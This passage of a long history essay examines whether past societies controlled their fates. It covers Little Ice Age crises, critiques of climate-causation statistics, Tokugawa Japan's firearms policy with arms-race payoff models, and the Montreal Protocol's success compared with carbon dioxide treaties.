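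Parker argues that cold struck societies that were already vulnerable, a combination he calls a "fatal synergy". Populations had grown almost everywhere in the sixteenth century, leaving many people in the crowded poverty that Malthus later described. Rulers then fought long wars with ever larger armies and taxed their subjects heavily to pay for them. David Parrott (2015), reviewing *Global Crisis* in the London Review of Books, stresses that natural disaster is only half of Parker's story. Without the wars, taxes and political blunders, the cold would have done considerably less harm.

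In China, drought and cold ruined harvests in the late 1630s and early 1640s, while the Ming government was raising taxes to fight the Manchus on its north-eastern frontier. Hungry peasants and deserting soldiers joined rebel armies. One of these armies, led by Li Zicheng, took Beijing in April 1644, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. Within weeks the Manchus drove Li out and put their own Qing dynasty in power.

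Central Europe during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) followed a similar pattern. White, Collet and colleagues (2025), in *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, say that climate did not directly cause the war but made it worse in several ways. Some effects were immediate, as when Hungarian troops crossed the frozen Morava river in February 1621. The delayed effects did more damage. Dry spells in the 1630s cut grain yields and stopped water mills, and armies that ran short of food plundered villages. The villagers, weakened by hunger and plague, could not cultivate their fields even after the weather improved. Districts far from the troops coped better with the bad weather.

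The death toll of the wider crisis is uncertain because nobody then counted the world's population, and any global figure has to rest on local records and impressions. Some people at the time thought that a third of the world had died, and Parker believes that much of the surviving evidence supports them. A third is about right for what is now Germany during the Thirty Years' War, but it looks much too high for Europe as a whole. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis*, estimate that Europe's annual population growth fell from 0.4 per cent to −0.3 per cent between 1620 and 1650. Even if the population had shrunk by 0.3 per cent in each of those thirty years, it would have fallen by only about 9 per cent.

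Parker's climate history has also drawn criticism. He dates the start of the cooling to the 1610s and its lowest point to the 1690s. Degroot (2014), reviewing *Global Crisis*, replies that most of the northern hemisphere had already cooled dramatically by the end of the sixteenth century and warmed a little in the 1630s. The cold also varied by region, and English colonists around Chesapeake Bay probably had fairly mild weather for most of the century. Parker even blames climate for the Great Fire of London in 1666, but the fire followed a warm, dry spell, which a cold, rainy climate makes less likely. White and colleagues are more favourable. They think global cooling after large eruptions in the 1640s and 1660s helps explain why separate crises came at the same time.

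Later events are a harder problem for Parker. The winter of 1695 was the worst in five hundred years, and January 1709 was colder still. More than a million people in France died of hunger, cold and disease between 1691 and 1701, and another 600,000 in the winter of 1708–9. Yet Parrott points out that the French did not revolt as they had in the 1640s. Parker told HistoryNet that the crisis ended because there were fewer people to feed, even though the climate stayed bad. This may be true of some countries, but France evidently still had more people than it could feed in a bad year.

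Comparing France with England raises the same doubt. *Navigating polycrisis* (2023) notes that the two countries faced the same cold and both had major upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s. Apart from those decades, their civil wars did not coincide, and France had its revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was relatively good.

### A test of what came first

Zhang and colleagues tried to test the whole sequence with statistics. They collected data on 16 variables from 1500 to 1800, nearly all for Europe, including temperature, grain yields, grain prices, wages, famines, body height, plagues, migrations, rebellions, wars and population. They compared the cold phase from 1560 to 1660 with the milder periods before and after it.

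In the cold phase, crop yields fell while the population kept growing, so grain prices rose and real wages fell. Europeans became about 2 cm shorter in the late sixteenth century. Social disturbances followed each drop in temperature by 1 to 15 years, and the number of wars rose by 41 per cent. Between 1620 and 1650, wars killed more than 12 times as many people per year as they had between 1500 and 1619. These deaths left fewer people to work the land, which cut food production further.

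To check the order of events, Zhang and colleagues used a test that the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. It asks whether the past of one variable helps to predict another. To test whether grain prices (x) affect war (y), one fits an equation such as:

y(t) = c + a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + b₁x(t−1) + b₂x(t−2) + … + error

The *a* terms predict this year's wars from the wars of earlier years, and the *b* terms add the grain prices of earlier years. If the *b* terms significantly improve the forecast, grain prices "Granger-cause" war. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 links between cold and population loss. All were significant at the 5 per cent level, and 13 at the stricter 1 per cent level. They concluded that climate change was "the ultimate cause" of large-scale crises in pre-industrial Europe, and that the economic decline it brought was the direct cause.

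Passing the test does not prove that one thing caused another. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm but does not cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The test also requires that the information in the suspected cause be unique to it, a condition that *Bibliometric Analysis of Granger Causality Studies* calls separability. Seventeenth-century Europe probably did not meet this condition, because high grain prices may have led to war, but wars also raised prices when armies ate grain and burned barns.

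Before correlating their data series, Zhang and colleagues smoothed each one to remove swings shorter than about 40 years. That leaves only a handful of separate ups and downs in three centuries, so any series that happened to turn for the worse around 1600 will correlate with all the others. All 120 possible pairs of variables were significantly correlated, which suggests that the test was not very selective. Zhang and colleagues also inferred their chain of causes partly from delays in these same three centuries of data, so their later tests of it were not independent. A 2014 follow-up, *Climate Change and Macro-Economic Cycles in Pre-Industrial Europe*, acknowledges that the earlier work used only smoothed data and left open how rainfall affected farming.

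Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation on earlier centuries. Using temperature alone, they calculated that Europe should have had "dark ages" from 1212 to 1381 and from 1568 to 1665. The second period fits well, but the first begins a century before the Great Famine of 1315. When they used grain prices instead, they classed 1360 to 1558 as a time of harmony, although plague kept returning and England had lost half its people by 1450.

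The first links in the chain are much more secure than the later ones. Wars and grain prices could not have caused the volcanic eruptions or dimmed the sun, and cold is known to stunt crops. Evidence from Korea also supports these links. *Cascading impacts of the Maunder Minimum on rainfall and society* (2025) uses the reports that local officials sent to the king between 1625 and 1910. Five of the eight years with the worst locust outbreaks fell in the period of few sunspots, which was cold and dry in Korea. About two would be expected by chance. Famine and epidemics followed poor harvests and pests.

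The path from hunger to war depends much more on what people do. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that correlations with temperature grew weaker further along the chain, and attributed this partly to human adaptation. White and colleagues warn that such studies can mistake an influence on a conflict's timing for a sufficient cause. A failed harvest may explain why people rebelled in one year and not five years later, but it doesn't explain why they had a government they wanted to overthrow.

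### The Dutch golden age

The coastal provinces of the Dutch Republic prospered from about 1590 to 1715, almost exactly the coldest part of the Little Ice Age. Amsterdam became the commercial capital of Europe, and the Dutch had unusually high levels of literacy and urbanisation. In the Undark interview *When the World Was Cold*, Degroot says these provinces were an anomaly because they relied heavily on waterborne trade and industry. This made them less exposed to a bad harvest at home. Their merchants had been importing goods from the Baltic since the fourteenth century, when floods destroyed much of their farmland.

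Some of the weather helped the Dutch. In *Crisis and Opportunity in a Changing Climate*, Degroot argues that the changed winds sped up the outward voyages of East India Company ships. Easterly winds also made it easier for Dutch warships to leave port and harder for the English to blockade them. When the climate briefly became milder in the 1650s, the Dutch navy did worse. Storms and floods killed people in the Republic too, but Degroot thinks the benefits of the cold outweighed the harm.

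Zhang and colleagues could reply that the Dutch do not contradict them, because they exempt trading economies from their conclusion, along with wet tropical countries and sparsely populated ones with plenty of land. But merchants, shipbuilders and town councils made the Republic a trading economy over several centuries. If trade decides whether cold leads to famine, they are conceding that the outcome depends on what people do as well as on temperature.

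Luck also played a part. Degroot includes the circumstances that nature imposes in his definition of resilience, and says that a vulnerable society "could simply be in the wrong place, at the wrong time". A farming community far from any port could not have copied the Dutch, and not every country could have lived by importing grain, because someone had to grow it.

Researchers who start from disasters and look for bad weather beforehand can easily miss cases like the Dutch Republic. Suppose severe droughts strike at random in one year out of ten. The chance of at least one drought in any fifteen years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent. About four out of five collapses would therefore come within fifteen years of an earlier drought, even if droughts had nothing to do with them. A fair test also has to count the droughts that were not followed by a collapse.

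Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, argue that the whole field "suffers from numerous biases" and often ignores how much past climate varied from place to place. They accept that climate change was sometimes destructive, but in numerous case studies they also found populations that survived, and often thrived, under climate pressure.

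Specialists in other periods have reached similar views. *The Climatic Resilience of the Sasanian Empire* (2025) disputes the claim that climate severely affected the empire that ruled Persia from 224 to 651, and criticises earlier work for relying on coincidences in timing. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (2023) presents strong evidence of drought when the Hittite empire in Anatolia fell, but treats climate change as part of the setting in which people made decisions, not as enough to make a society rise or fall.

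### Who went hungry

Institutions often determined whether a bad harvest became a famine, and for whom. In Sweden, cold weather ruined crops in 1696 and 1697. According to *Famine Foods* (2026), access to grain depended on trade and on how regions supplied one another, as well as on the local harvest. A district with a poor harvest could manage if its neighbours had spare grain and could transport it.

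Ottoman Anatolia had a severe drought from 1591 to 1596. Famine followed, and a disease spread through the weakened cattle and sheep. The government, which was at war, kept requisitioning sheep from the depleted flocks, though it could have taken fewer. *Modelling Climate and Societal Resilience in the Eastern Mediterranean* (2018) identifies these demands as the trigger of the Celâlî Rebellion, which lasted from 1596 to 1610. Parts of the empire lost at least half their people between the 1580s and the 1630s.

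Something similar happened on a smaller scale wherever landlords and governments raised rents or taxes in hard winters, or kept the poor off common land. White and colleagues note that poor people relied on shared resources and charity to survive such winters, so these measures could kill them even without violence.

Catalonia responded both well and badly. After a disastrous flood in November 1617 and crop failures the next year, local courts prosecuted women on charges of conjuring the weather. Catalan courts executed more than 1,000 people for witchcraft in the early modern period, mostly in the early seventeenth century. The more centralised kingdoms of the Spanish monarchy executed almost nobody for it then, and royal intervention had stopped the Catalan trials by 1630. In the spring of 1631, when drought and war had made bread scarce, riots broke out in Barcelona. The city council took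 over bread production and introduced rationing. Its controls later led to a quarrel with the cathedral, in which the council cut off the cathedral's water and the church excommunicated the entire city government.

### What "at the mercy of climate" can mean

Everyone in the seventeenth century was at the mercy of the climate in the sense that nobody could choose the weather, but people may have changed the climate by accident. In a letter responding to Parrott's review, Chris Sinha cites work by the scientists Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin on the Americas after 1492. European diseases, war and enslavement reduced the population there from over 50 million to about 6 million by 1650, and forest and grassland grew back over more than 50 million hectares of abandoned land. The new vegetation absorbed carbon dioxide, which would have cooled the planet. This cooling cannot explain the start of the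 Little Ice Age, which began two centuries before Columbus sailed. Even if the effect was large, people did not control it, because nobody knew it was happening. People began deliberately protecting the atmosphere only in the twentieth century.

Calvin's claim requires the stronger view that climate decided what became of people, which the evidence doesn't support. Dutch merchants, Swedish farmers and Anatolian herders all lived through the Little Ice Age, and the harm they suffered depended heavily on trade, taxes and war. Their societies could influence that harm, though some people had far more influence than others. The Anatolian herders who lost their sheep had no say in the requisitions, so their society chose its response only in the sense that some members chose for the rest.

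Control was possible where people could see the problem and manage it locally. In 1650 a Barcelona official compiled the *Book of Fountains*, which recorded what the city had learned about managing water during three decades of severe shortages. It covered water rights, distribution and maintenance. The council ordered that the book never leave the city, so that later generations could use it, and also wanted it as evidence for the city's legal claims to the water. Council members did not know why the climate had changed, but they understood their pipes and fountains, chose how to share the water, and could change arrangements that failed.

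War is harder to classify. Parker counts it among the human causes of the crisis, and rulers did choose to fight. But many would have said they had no choice because their neighbours were arming.

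## War: firearms in Japan, 1543 to 1868

In sixteenth-century Japan, a lord whose neighbours had better weapons could lose his land and his life. Central government had broken down after 1467, and regional lords (daimyo) fought each other for more than a century. In 1543 a storm drove a ship to the southern island of Tanegashima, where Portuguese traders on board showed the local lord their matchlock muskets. According to Japan's land and tourism ministry (MLIT), he immediately bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them.

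Simpler handguns had reached Japan from China earlier (Galindo García 2026, *Tools and regalia*), but the new type spread much faster. Several towns were making copies by 1545. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30 per cent of its soldiers carried guns. In the campaign of 1600 that decided the civil wars, the Date family of Sendai fielded 1,200 musketeers, 850 spearmen, 420 horsemen and 200 archers.

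Tokugawa Ieyasu won that campaign and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family governed from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1867. The early Tokugawa shoguns made it very hard for anyone to start another war. From 1607 they allowed only one town to make guns and powder, and its gunsmiths needed approval from Edo for every sale. The shogunate later paid these gunsmiths even when they made nothing, so that they would not look for other customers. It also required the daimyo to make regular, expensive stays in Edo and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. After a rebellion at Shimabara and Amakusa in 1637–38, Japan had no large-scale war for over two hundred years.

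The shogunate restricted foreign contact in the same decades. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch to an artificial island at Nagasaki. Trade with China, Korea and a few other neighbours continued under tight limits. European armies meanwhile replaced the matchlock with the flintlock and later with rifles. The Japanese had known of flintlocks since 1643 but treated them as gifts and curiosities. By the 1820s, a few scholars were warning that the country could not defend itself without foreign weapons.

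In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone, so it let the daimyo buy weapons too, knowing that they might use them against the shogunate. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought weapons, and in 1868 their forces put a new government in power under the emperor. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that reorganised armies and new technology helped to bring down the old order, so the fighting was more than a consequence of the political upheaval. The new government built arsenals and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it banned most people, including former samurai, from wearing swords in public.

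### Perrin's reading and the historians' reply

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the middle part of this history famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the Japanese mastered and improved firearms, then gave them up after 1637 and went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin had fought in the Korean War and hoped the Japanese example would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons.

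A text published by the Nippon Foundation lists Perrin's three main explanations: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, they despised a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce, and foreigners thought Japan too strong to invade. Perrin also concluded that a country can be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. In *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Richard Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that conclusion.

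Specialists have disputed Perrin's claim that Japan turned away from firearms. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises decades of work by Japanese historians who found guns all over the country. A survey of part of the Kumamoto domain counted 1,630 guns held by villagers in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After the rebellion of 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. His successor gave them back in 1639, just when Perrin says the country was giving up guns.

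Villagers used guns mainly to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from crops. The samurai despised guns less than Perrin thought. Galindo García reports that schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject between 1608 and 1621, and that from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a musket salvo.

Peace alone may not explain the decline in gunmaking. The gunsmiths of Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s, but 3,883 in 1653, after fifteen years without a battle. Farmers and hunters were buying them. Output fell to about 500 a year or fewer by the end of the century, and the steepest falls followed new restrictions. Some of the demand then moved to local and illegal gunsmiths, whose output is missing from these figures. Peace explains why nobody developed better guns for the battlefield, but regulation probably did more to shrink the official workshops.

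The Japanese largely gave up shooting each other. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to destroy any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Villagers who rose up against high taxes brought guns to signal with, and a lord who shot at them risked losing his legitimacy. Villages decided who could hold a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. This restraint was deliberate and more impressive than Perrin's version because people still had guns.

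### Why rivals adopt each other's weapons

The lords of the civil wars had much less choice. The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes the general mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition can make this roughly true. When one group gains an advantage from a new weapon or way of producing goods, rivals that don't adopt it become weaker, until they adopt the technology or a stronger group conquers them. Eventually nearly every surviving group uses it, including those whose members never wanted it.

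A simple example shows why good intentions may not help. Suppose two neighbouring states each have 10 units of wealth, and arming costs 3 units. If only one state arms, it can seize 5 units from the other, but if both arm, neither can seize anything.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| **A arms** | A 12, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

If B does not arm, A gets 12 by arming and 10 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 7 by arming and 5 by holding back. A does better by arming in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore arm and get 7 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if neither armed. Fear of being left with 5 is enough to make them arm, even if neither ruler is greedy.

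This is a collective action problem, like the one that kept English wages low. A and B each choose freely, but neither can ensure that nobody arms, because each controls only its own decision. This problem is missing from the more optimistic view of Zimmerman (2026), who argues in *Palladium Magazine* that people determine the character of their technology and can always build something new if they dislike the result.

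The result depends on the numbers, and there are at least three ways to change it. One is a central authority that punishes whoever arms. With a fine of 3, a state that arms alone gets 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 it would have had. If its neighbour arms, it gets 4 by arming too and 5 by holding back. Any fine above 2 makes holding back the better choice in both cases. The authority also has to find out who is arming. If it catches only one offender in five, the fine has to be above 10, which is everything the state started with. The shogunate also had trouble detecting offenders. According to MLIT, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden gun works, which his domain ran until the nineteenth century.

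The second way is for the states to deal with each other repeatedly. Each can promise to stay unarmed for as long as the other does. If *p* is the chance that the relationship lasts another year, keeping the promise is worth 10/(1 − *p*) in total. A state that breaks it gets 12 in the first year and 7 in each later year, because its neighbour arms in response, for a total of 12 + 7*p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping the promise is worth more if *p* is above 0.4. But the threat to arm in response deters cheating only if the victim can survive a surprise attack and retaliate.

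The third factor is distance. If attacking across an ocean uses up 6 to seize 5, nobody will do it, and an unarmed state is safe. If better ships reduce that 6 to 1, a state that arms and attacks ends up with 11, and an unarmed state is no longer safe.

Japan went through all these conditions in three centuries. While the daimyo were rivals, guns spread across the country within a few decades. Once a central government controlled them and no foreign power threatened to invade, the design of military guns barely changed for two hundred years. When foreign warships arrived and the shogunate lost control, the domains rearmed within fifteen years. The samurai were the ruling class and prized their swords throughout, so their culture can't explain both the rapid spread of guns and the long pause that followed. But the same government brought both peace and regulation, so we can't tell from this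 case how much each contributed to the pause.

Competition seems to have similar effects elsewhere. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, note that most countries depend heavily on technology invented abroad and argue that governments adopt it faster when they fear attack or coercion by other states. Dafoe accepts that over a few years, in one workshop or ministry, people can choose among many designs for many reasons. He thinks competition has its clearest effect over long periods and large areas, where there are enough rivals to eliminate the choices that leave a society weak.

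### War and the spread of large states

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues tested an idea of this kind on three thousand years of history. They wanted to explain why people who once lived in small groups came to live in huge states. Large states need institutions that make strangers cooperate, such as a civil service, and these take a lot of resources to maintain. Turchin and colleagues proposed that such institutions spread because societies without them lost wars.

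Their simulation divides a map of Africa, Europe and Asia into squares, and each farming square begins as a small independent society. Societies attack their neighbours, and those with more land and stronger institutions are more likely to win. The winner takes over the loser's territory and may impose its own institutions there. Large states can also break up, especially if their institutions are weak. War is most intense where military technologies such as chariots and cavalry have arrived, and less intense in mountains. These technologies arrive first near the grasslands of central Eurasia.

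Turchin and colleagues compared their model's results with data on where and when large states existed between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model explained 65 per cent of the variance in how common large states were across places and periods. When they removed the spread of military technology from the model, it explained only 16 per cent.

That is a strong result for such a simple model, but it doesn't fully establish that war made states. Other things may have spread along the same routes as horses, and if the model leaves them out, their effects will look like effects of war. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), a later statistical study, found that how long a region had farmed also mattered. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) used a more detailed model of the same three millennia. That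 model matched the record only when it included several regional advances in warfare and farming that depended on circumstance, and changing where or when they happened changed the outcome. The broad trend towards large states may have been hard to avoid, but which states grew, and when, was much less inevitable.

Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, compared Japan with Europe and concluded that stronger government, not the arrival of guns, was the main cause of the change in how armies fought. This fits Turchin and colleagues' emphasis on institutions. Lords gained little from buying muskets unless they could tax, supply and drill thousands of men.

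If Turchin and colleagues are even roughly right, Calvin has a better case about war than about climate. Unlike drought, war between neighbours singles out communities for the way they govern themselves, because it removes those that choose to stay small or spend little on soldiers, however content their members are. This can happen without anyone preferring empires, and it may be one reason why, as Scheidel found, most of humanity lived in a few large empires two thousand years ago.

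### What isolation made possible

For about two centuries, the Tokugawa shoguns came close to controlling whether their country was at war. They understood that armed rivals could overthrow them, aimed to prevent it, and succeeded. They could also adjust their policies. In the late seventeenth century the shogun Tsunayoshi discouraged farmers from using live ammunition against animals, and in the 1720s the later shogun Yoshimune encouraged it again. This passes the four-part test except on the question of who was in control. Villagers had some bargaining power over their own lords, but no say in a system that relied on hostages and on threats to destroy whole villages. A small ruling group controlled the country's military future, and the rest of the population mostly benefited from the peace.

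Even the shoguns' control depended on the absence of a foreign enemy able to reach Japan in force. Their policy of seclusion does not fully explain that absence, since a ban on foreigners keeps out only those who are too weak or too far away to ignore it. As Perrin's point about Japan's reputation suggests, Europeans in the early seventeenth century had good reason not to attack a country with so many experienced musketeers. The guns of the civil wars therefore probably helped keep Japan safe long enough for later generations to neglect them.

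By the 1840s that protection had gone, and so had much of the shogunate's ability to change course. Sakuma Shōzan, a military scholar, reported in 1842 that the defences of Edo's coast were poor. Tokugawa Nariaki, a senior member of the ruling family, tried to raise money for rearmament and failed. After 1853 the Japanese could no longer keep relying on matchlocks, but they still had other choices, and they chose well enough to escape colonisation.

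Perrin hoped that the whole world could follow Japan's example. The blogger lupusyonderboy, who retells the story in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, objects that a central government disarmed Japan and that there is no world government to do the same. Humanity does share Tokugawa Japan's other advantage, the absence of an outside threat. Without a world government, states that want to escape the arms example have to change its payoffs by agreement, as some treaties do.

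## Steering that worked: the repair of the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good candidate for a case in which humanity controlled part of its future. It is one treaty that changed the incentives, and under it governments ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators and drove the spray out of aerosol cans. CFCs were cheap, barely toxic and nonflammable, and for more than forty years nobody knew that they did serious harm.

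### From a prediction to a treaty

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage it. Because CFCs are so stable, they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

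Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom reacts with an ozone molecule and turns it into ordinary oxygen. A second reaction frees the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this "hole". Chlorine destroys ozone there with the help of clouds that form only in extremely cold air (NOAA, 2026). A ring of winds around Antarctica, the polar vortex, traps that air.

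Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a few weeks before aircraft measurements removed most of the doubt that CFCs had caused the hole. At first it only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

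### The world the treaty avoided

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years. That world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The heavy losses at the poles lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes, where much of the world's population lives.

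In a simulation of a world that never regulated CFCs, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics hardly changed until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. People there who waited for clear signs of damage would have had very little time to respond, and CFCs stay in the air for decades after production stops.

The simulation assumed unregulated growth, but the American aerosol ban shows that some countries were prepared to act without a treaty, and more would surely have followed as skin cancer rose. The treaty therefore probably prevented less than the full 67 per cent. Even so, countries acting separately would have started later, and manufacturers could have moved to wherever CFCs were still legal. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

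### How the repair is going

Every four years the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer. The 2022 edition expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full volume is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

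The 2022 dates may be too early. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that this exemption was based on the assumptions that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Emissions have been much more persistent than expected. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the resulting delay to full recovery at about seven years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites spacecraft debris as another cause and gives a possible delay of up to a decade.

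The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was small, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The concentration of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better guide, and WMO reports that it has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to its level before the hole appeared.

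The treaty's members have also caught and corrected a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to make almost none. Using measurements from stations in Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and emissions soon fell again.

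That correction depended on instruments being in the right place. The monitoring network is now shrinking, and *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

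### Why countries joined

A sovereign country can refuse to sign a treaty, and usually nobody can punish it for leaving one. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett concludes that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. The Montreal Protocol did this partly through trade restrictions. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later they stopped importing from those countries any products that contained CFCs.

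Suppose there are ten similar countries. A country that gives up CFCs loses 3 units but gives each of the ten, including itself, 1 unit of protection. If all ten join a treaty to give up CFCs, each gets 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 0 if nobody does. But a country that stays out while the other nine join gets 9. Now suppose the members also ban trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 units for each member it can no longer trade with.

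| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no trade ban | Payoff from staying out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

Staying out is always better by 2 units without the ban, but with the ban, joining is better once five others have joined. The ban serves the same purpose as the fine in the arms example, but it needs no central authority because each member enforces it at its own border. If everyone joins, nobody loses any trade.

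The table also shows that the ban has no force if nobody has joined, so each country still does best to stay out. The negotiators therefore agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The example also leaves out what members lose from a ban. If they lost 0.5 units for each outsider, a country would want to join only after seven others had. Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility for a climate treaty, partly because countries hesitate to carry out threats that hurt themselves.

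For some countries, the real problem was easier than the one in the table. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion. Estimates that far ahead are rough, but the costs would have to be more than sixty times higher to exceed even that smaller benefit. So the United States had good reason to give up CFCs whatever others did, and it had the market power to make its trade ban hurt.

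It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, produced about a quarter of them. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but it expected to sell substitutes and preferred a worldwide rule to one that applied only to American firms.

Poorer countries had less reason to join, because they had done little to cause the problem and hundreds of millions of their people were hoping to buy their first refrigerator. China and India stayed out at first, but joined soon after the members set up a fund in 1990 to pay for the change. In Kigali the members agreed on a fund budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier budgets.

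### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox was another success. In 1967, when the disease was still infecting more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to eradicate it. Health workers looked for each new outbreak and vaccinated the people around it until the virus had nobody left to infect. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Their interests coincided because no country could stop vaccinating until every country was free of the disease. Biology also made eradication easier, since smallpox had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of vaccine gave years of protection. Other eradication campaigns have lacked some of these advantages, and the one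 against malaria, which began in 1955, failed.

### Why carbon dioxide has been harder

People have understood the basic danger of carbon dioxide for as long as that of CFCs, and governments have tried to deal with it by treaty since 1992. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to a record of about 38 billion in 2025. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits only for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

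Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, points out that the Montreal Protocol has reduced greenhouse gases more than Kyoto did. Its purpose was to protect ozone, but CFCs also trap heat. Kyoto lacked almost everything that had helped Montreal succeed. A few dozen factories made CFCs, whereas nearly every power station, vehicle, steelworks and heating boiler emitted carbon dioxide. When Kyoto was adopted in 1997, clean substitutes were expensive or did not exist. Poorer countries also need much larger payments. In 2024 governments set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, more than a thousand times the ozone fund's yearly budget.

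Trade limits are also harder to use against carbon dioxide. Customs officers can check a shipment for CFCs, but they can't inspect it for the carbon dioxide released when the goods were made, and making almost any product releases some. FERDI's *Rethinking climate change governance*, a set of slides from a French development institute, adds that Kyoto limited only the emissions a country produced, while Montreal limited both production and consumption. So a country could meet its Kyoto target by importing steel instead of making it. The European Union has begun to address this with a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods from 2026.

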